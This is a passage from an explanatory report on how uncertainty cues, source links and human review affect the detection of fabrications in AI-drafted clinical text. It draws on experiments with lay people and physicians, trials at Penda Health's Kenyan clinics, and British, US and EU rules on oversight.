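Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their judgment. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies had about nine and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across the three models tested, people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies. A discharge summary that explains why metformin suits a patient may be more convincing than one that only lists the drug, even if the patient never took it.

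Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation with selected data, so it doesn't show how people would behave with a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

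Distrusting the model did not by itself make people more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Scores and shaded words

A system can also display its confidence as a number. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three confidence displays with no display. The 192 participants had degrees but no medical jobs, and each answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

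| Display | Accepted the AI's right answers | Accepted its wrong answers | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. The single score and the step scores made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. Shaded words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers.

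The step scores also discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One of them said the AI tool seemed to summarise all the key information. A detailed display of doubt can apparently make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

The quality of the confidence scores may explain the disappointing accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues got the numerical scores by asking GPT-4o mini to rate its confidence, and such scores are often too high for wrong answers. The researchers also deliberately did not limit the test to questions on which the scores were good. The experiment therefore tests the kind of confidence display a company could easily add today, rather than a well-calibrated one.

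Highlighting worked much better in an earlier experiment, where the researchers made sure it pointed to the errors. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to pick the car with more cargo space for its length. The software coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For one group, it also coloured the other measurements green. The third and last choice included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

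On that choice, 26% of people without highlighting picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw red and green. All three groups did about equally well on the two easier choices, so the colours did not lead people to reject good information. The groups' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the improvement in decisions.

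The colour highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question about the difficult pair, compared with 2 of 19 without it. When the first answer was correct, only 5 of 24 people with highlighting asked one.

Several features of this experiment favoured highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Errors therefore tended to have low probabilities, and asking again usually produced the right answer. The colours also marked only measurements, which people could easily check. In the medical experiment, the shading could appear on any word, and a low probability may mean only that another word would have worked equally well. A false drug name with a probability of 0.99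 would have no shading. A hospital highlighting a discharge summary would probably do better to mark drugs and doses that the chart doesn't support than words with low probabilities.

### Links that people may not open

Of these cues, only source links give people something to check an answer against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested them in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were right and some were wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

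Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A developer who edits answers to read smoothly may therefore remove contradictions that help users spot wrong answers.

But sources also made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. That is reasonable if they have read the source, but often they haven't. In the experiment on hedges, people opened at least one link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, depending on the group, yet said they had used their own reading of the sources for 64% to 72%. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of the link agreed with it.

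People opened links more often in the experiment on confidence displays, where the group without a display opened them on 55.7% of questions. The interface in that experiment placed the links and a search panel prominently beside each answer. Participants in both experiments had to find the right answer, so people may open fewer links in everyday use.

If readers open links for a third of the answers, with no idea which answers are wrong, they can catch at most about a third of the errors this way. Readers who don't open a link won't notice if the cited page fails to support the claim. For them, the link, like a long explanation, makes the answer more convincing whether or not it is true. Showing the relevant sentence from the source beside the claim might help, because readers wouldn't need to click, but these experiments did not test that.

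### From one session to daily work

The experiments on warnings, risk cards, hedges and confidence displays typically took participants about 16 to 24 minutes. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see the same warning 100 times in a working week. She will presumably stop noticing it, as people do with other unchanging messages, but a single session can't show how quickly. A cue that varies may hold her attention longer, unless frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue.

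Users may also change over time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a theory, not a measured pattern, in which people first avoid AI, then use it sensibly, and finally depend on it so much that they stop overseeing it. If that is right, a test on new users would overstate how well a cue works after a year.

Acting on a cue also takes time. With impersonal hedges, people spent about 23 seconds longer on questions where the AI hedged (2.23 minutes on average) than on the rest (1.84 minutes). Participants were free to take that time, but a doctor between appointments may not be. If she can't check a doubtful claim, she has to accept it or leave it out, and she may leave out something that was needed.

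Patients and professionals need different things from a cue. Most participants in these experiments were lay people, who could seldom judge a medical answer from its content. Professionals can compare the answer with what they know, but that protects them only partly. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading AI explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. General training doesn't fully protect professionals either. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored lower when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

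None of these experiments tested a cue on practising clinicians. The closest was the trial of the ChatGPT disclaimer, in which medical students mostly kept their own diagnosis with or without the disclaimer. However, they had settled on a diagnosis before they saw the AI's view, whereas a doctor who opens a finished draft has not. The lay results may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors would treat a highlighted drug in a discharge summary. A pharmacist who sees the highlight can check the chart for the prescription, but a patient reading the summary at home may only be able to phone the hospital and ask.

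## How well does human review work, and what do regulators ask of it?

In most of the clinical systems described so far, a person makes the final check. A doctor, for example, reads the draft discharge summary, corrects it and signs it. If the draft lists metformin but the patient's chart doesn't, she is supposed to notice. How well this protects patients depends on the share of errors she catches. Few studies have measured that share directly, but in several, researchers planted errors and recorded how physicians handled them.

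### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the participants got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

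| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because the advice contained no errors in half of the second group's cases. If that group was as accurate as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the three with flawed advice (76.1 is the average of 90.5 and 61.7). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was presumably larger.

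However, the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap is help that the other group didn't get, and only the rest is harm from being misled. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. But it does show that trained physicians who are free to ignore an AI system can still do much worse when its advice is wrong.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a cue on 72 physicians trained in AI. They again had six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of them contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations,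 although the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

That is better than the warnings and confidence displays did in most of the experiments on lay people, probably because the light differed from case to case. But the result may overstate how well the light works, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and three other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models often make the same one, so the light could be green despite the error.

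Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

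| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but they still failed more than half the time. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. A real tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also concerns a single rating, whereas a discharge summary contains dozens of statements, most of them correct.

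### Deciding before seeing the answer

A hospital could have the clinician decide before seeing the model's comments. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians' deference was particularly strong when they first saw an explanation written by a language model.

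But *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because deferring to a model that is usually right raises the average score, even though it also means accepting the model's mistakes. When most of the advice is sound, the average score is therefore poor evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches.

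Deciding first doesn't always stop people from following bad advice either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' unaided answers with their answers to the same questions when a language model helped them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer, and their judgment strongly affected how they responded when the model disagreed with them.

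| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The supporting sources were not assigned at random. Wrong answers for which a physician can find apparent support may also be more plausible, and she might have accepted some of them without any citation. Still, the table fits the earlier finding that a link can make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is true. The same physicians rejected nearly all of the wrong answers that seemed to lack support but accepted most of those that seemed to have it, so a reviewer's catch rate can vary with the answers she reviews.

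For a discharge summary, deciding first would mean writing the summary before reading the AI's version, which would defeat the purpose of the draft. A doctor could more easily do this for just the riskiest parts, for example by listing the drugs the patient should go home with before she opens the draft. Metformin would then stand out because it isn't on her list.

### Editing is not the same as catching errors

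Hospitals rarely know how many errors reviewers miss, but their software records what reviewers change. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed such records for 75 health professionals in New York City whose system drafted replies to patients' messages. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts had raised the share from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to read for no benefit.

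*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians at other hospitals that had tried such drafts also used few of them and nearly always edited the ones they used.

So clinicians don't simply send whatever the software writes, but low use and frequent editing are weak evidence about fabrication. The drafts generally ran longer than clinicians' own replies, and a nurse may reject one for its length alone. A nurse may also change a draft's greeting and leave a wrong dose in place. Light editing doesn't show that a draft was accurate either, as the comparison at NYU Langone made clear. We can measure how many errors reviewers catch only if someone knows where the errors are before the review.

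### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

An evaluation in Kenya comes close to this. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. In 2024 it introduced AI Consult, a tool that comments on clinicians' notes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get comments.

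For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found hallucinations in 50 records (3.4%), mostly mistaken drug names or acronyms the model had expanded wrongly. They judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. The clinicians had therefore kept harmful advice out of the notes in only 48 of the 115 cases, about 42%.

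The 42% figure is rough because some clinicians may have planned the harmful step before the model suggested it, and because it covers all harmful advice, not just fabrications. The tool also removed risks. In 118 records, a danger in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version. But clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all records, even though the advice almost always agreed with local guidelines. It is therefore worrying that more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the notes.

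Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Penda's own quality team had checked 100 random cases from the early months of the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough documentation to judge. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 0.03% (0.922⁹⁹). Changes in the tool might explain some of the difference, but the team probably applied a more lenient standard.

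### Red, yellow and green

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version used GPT-4o and ran in the background whenever a clinician finished a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on, though she could keep her decision.

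Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to make the red alerts less sensitive, because in early tests missing details in a patient's history triggered them too often.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. Together, the two groups handled 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

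In the main period, from March on, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided a diagnostic error in one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so most errors remained. The panel's standards were strict, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

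The colours carried real information, as the share of visits with an error shows:

| Last colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

However, a third of the treatments with a green tick contained an error, so a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often be wrong.

The alerts did little until Penda's managers promoted their use. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left problems marked red about as often as those who couldn't, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, which could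 be chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. Reviewing also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

The study doesn't show that clinicians catch fabrications, because its panel graded the clinicians' decisions, not the model's comments. If the model invented a drug interaction and the clinician dismissed it, the panel would have seen nothing wrong, and the study didn't count how often this happened. One clinician mentioned "errors or AI hallucination cases" in a survey. OpenAI, which makes the model used, GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse the results.

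### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the tool, but the difference could easily be chance. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians' notes were better with the tool, and experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

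An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' choice unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse, at least 634 of those cases involved sound advice, so the clinicians' usual mistake was to ignore some or all of a good recommendation.

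Ignoring alerts and automation bias look like opposites, but both may happen because the easiest thing for a busy clinician to do is leave the text alone. If she does, an alert about her own note has no effect, and a draft written by the model goes into the record unchanged. When the clinician writes and the model only comments, a fabrication stays out of the record unless she puts it there, even if she isn't vigilant. The drawback is that she has to write the note herself.

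### What gets past two checks

Hospitals can combine an automatic filter with a human reviewer. Suppose a system writes 100,000 sentences and, as in the GPT-4 notes, 1.47% of them contain a fabrication. That makes 1,470. A filter that catches 60% leaves 588. If a reviewer then catches 70% of those, about 176 remain. In general,

fabrications left = N × π × (1 − r) × (1 − h)

where N is the number of sentences, π the share that are fabricated, r the share of fabrications that the filter catches and h the share of the remaining ones that the reviewer catches. The 60% and 70% are invented for the example.

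Together, the two checks remove 88% of the fabrications. If the 100,000 sentences are divided into about 3,300 notes of 30 sentences each, and no note has more than one fabrication, roughly one note in 19 would still contain one. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would sign about one note with a fabrication every day.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the fabrications that the filter missed as she is at catching the others. She probably isn't, because fabrications that are hard for software to detect are often hard for people too. Both can easily catch a drug that the chart never mentions and that makes no sense for the patient. But if a summary lists metformin for a patient who has diabetes, and whose old notes discuss the drug, it is hard for either to detect that nobody prescribed it.

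Suppose half of the fabrications are easy to catch and half are hard. The filter catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which is still 60% overall. The reviewer working alone would catch 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, which is still 70% overall.

| Fabrications | At the start | After the filter | After the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 735 | 74 | 4 |
| Hard | 735 | 514 | 283 |
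| All | 1,470 | 588 | 287 |

Now 287 fabrications remain instead of 176, although neither check has become worse on average. Nearly all of the 287 are hard to catch. The reviewer catches only about half of the fabrications that reach her, because the filter has already removed most of the easy ones.

At worst, the filter misses everything the reviewer would miss. A reviewer who catches 70% on her own misses 441 of the 1,470, so all 441 survive and the filter only makes her work faster. A hospital that knows only the two averages can't tell whether the number that survive is closer to 176 or 441. To find out, it has to measure how well reviewers do on text that has already passed the filter.

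Filtering can also make human reviewers less careful. About one sentence in 68 contains a fabrication before filtering, and about one in 170 afterwards. A reviewer who seldom finds anything may start to skim. If she then catches only half of the 588 fabrications left after filtering, 294 remain, even if none of them are hard cases.

### What the British regulator asks for

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, including some AI software. Through its AI Airlock programme, it works with companies to test how the rules apply to real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a February 2025 meeting where clinicians, regulators, researchers and companies discussed hallucinations. The report, which is not formal policy, recommends grounding AI systems in verified data, keeping people in charge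 of decisions, and adapting the methods manufacturers use to manage risk.

Some participants proposed sorting uses into three groups. They said AI should never work without human oversight in "no-go areas", where an error could have severe consequences. They would treat clinical notes and summaries as "caution zones" that need close human monitoring, and administrative work as one of the "safe zones".

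The report's example of grounding is SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions from British national guidelines and withholds an answer when it finds nothing relevant. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. GPT-4o without the guidelines produced 6 in 80 tests (7.5%). But SmartGuideline gave no answer when it should have in 35 of its tests (10.5%), which GPT-4o never did. A clinician can see when the tool gives no answer and look up the guideline, but can't see from a summary that it has left out a penicillin allergy.

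The report calls a strong role for people "paramount" and describes the user as a major part of how the risk is controlled. But it also warns that even experienced reviewers may miss errors, and that current methods of assessing risk don't account for how well users can detect hallucinations. British law says that manufacturers should reduce risk mainly through safe design, which would make human review a secondary safeguard. Participants suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before a product is approved and monitoring it afterwards. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) likewise calls for AI-specific safety measures within risk management.

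The second phase of the programme ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software that writes and summarises clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). By then, the agency had become more sceptical of review. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* says that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because people tend to check less as they get used to a system that is usually right. If so, reviewers who catch 70% of errors in the first month could catch far fewer a year later. Utah's acne pilot also reduces checking over time, but on a published schedule, whereas a hospital may not notice that its doctors are checking less carefully.

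### Review in other rules

In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England also expects clinicians to review what a scribe writes before relying on it. Review is one of several measures in the guidance, as it is in the MHRA's workshop report.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The condition doesn't require them to actually carry out this review. The study of 46 physicians suggests that showing the basis can both help and harm, since apparent support from a source made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

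California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, gives review even more weight. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. A message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed is exempt from both requirements. The exemption doesn't depend on how carefully the professional read the message or how many errors such reviews catch.

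The exemption for reviewed messages is defensible because experiments suggest that patients lose little without a disclaimer, and it gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages. But patients who receive a reviewed message have no sign that AI wrote it, so they have less reason to question a wrong dose that the reviewer missed.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

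Awareness and training are sensible requirements, but the physicians in Pakistan still did much worse with flawed advice after 20 hours of training. The authority to override a system doesn't guarantee effective review either. The Kenyan clinicians always had that authority, yet more than half of the first version's harmful recommendations appeared in their final notes, and they later disregarded many valid alerts. Measures with better evidence are more specific, such as a warning that varies with the case, or managers who follow up on ignored alerts.

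A hospital can also measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. It could insert known errors into drafts about fictional patients, ask doctors to review them as usual, and count the errors that remain. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the doctors had begun to check less, and running the drafts through the automatic filter first would show how many errors both checks miss.
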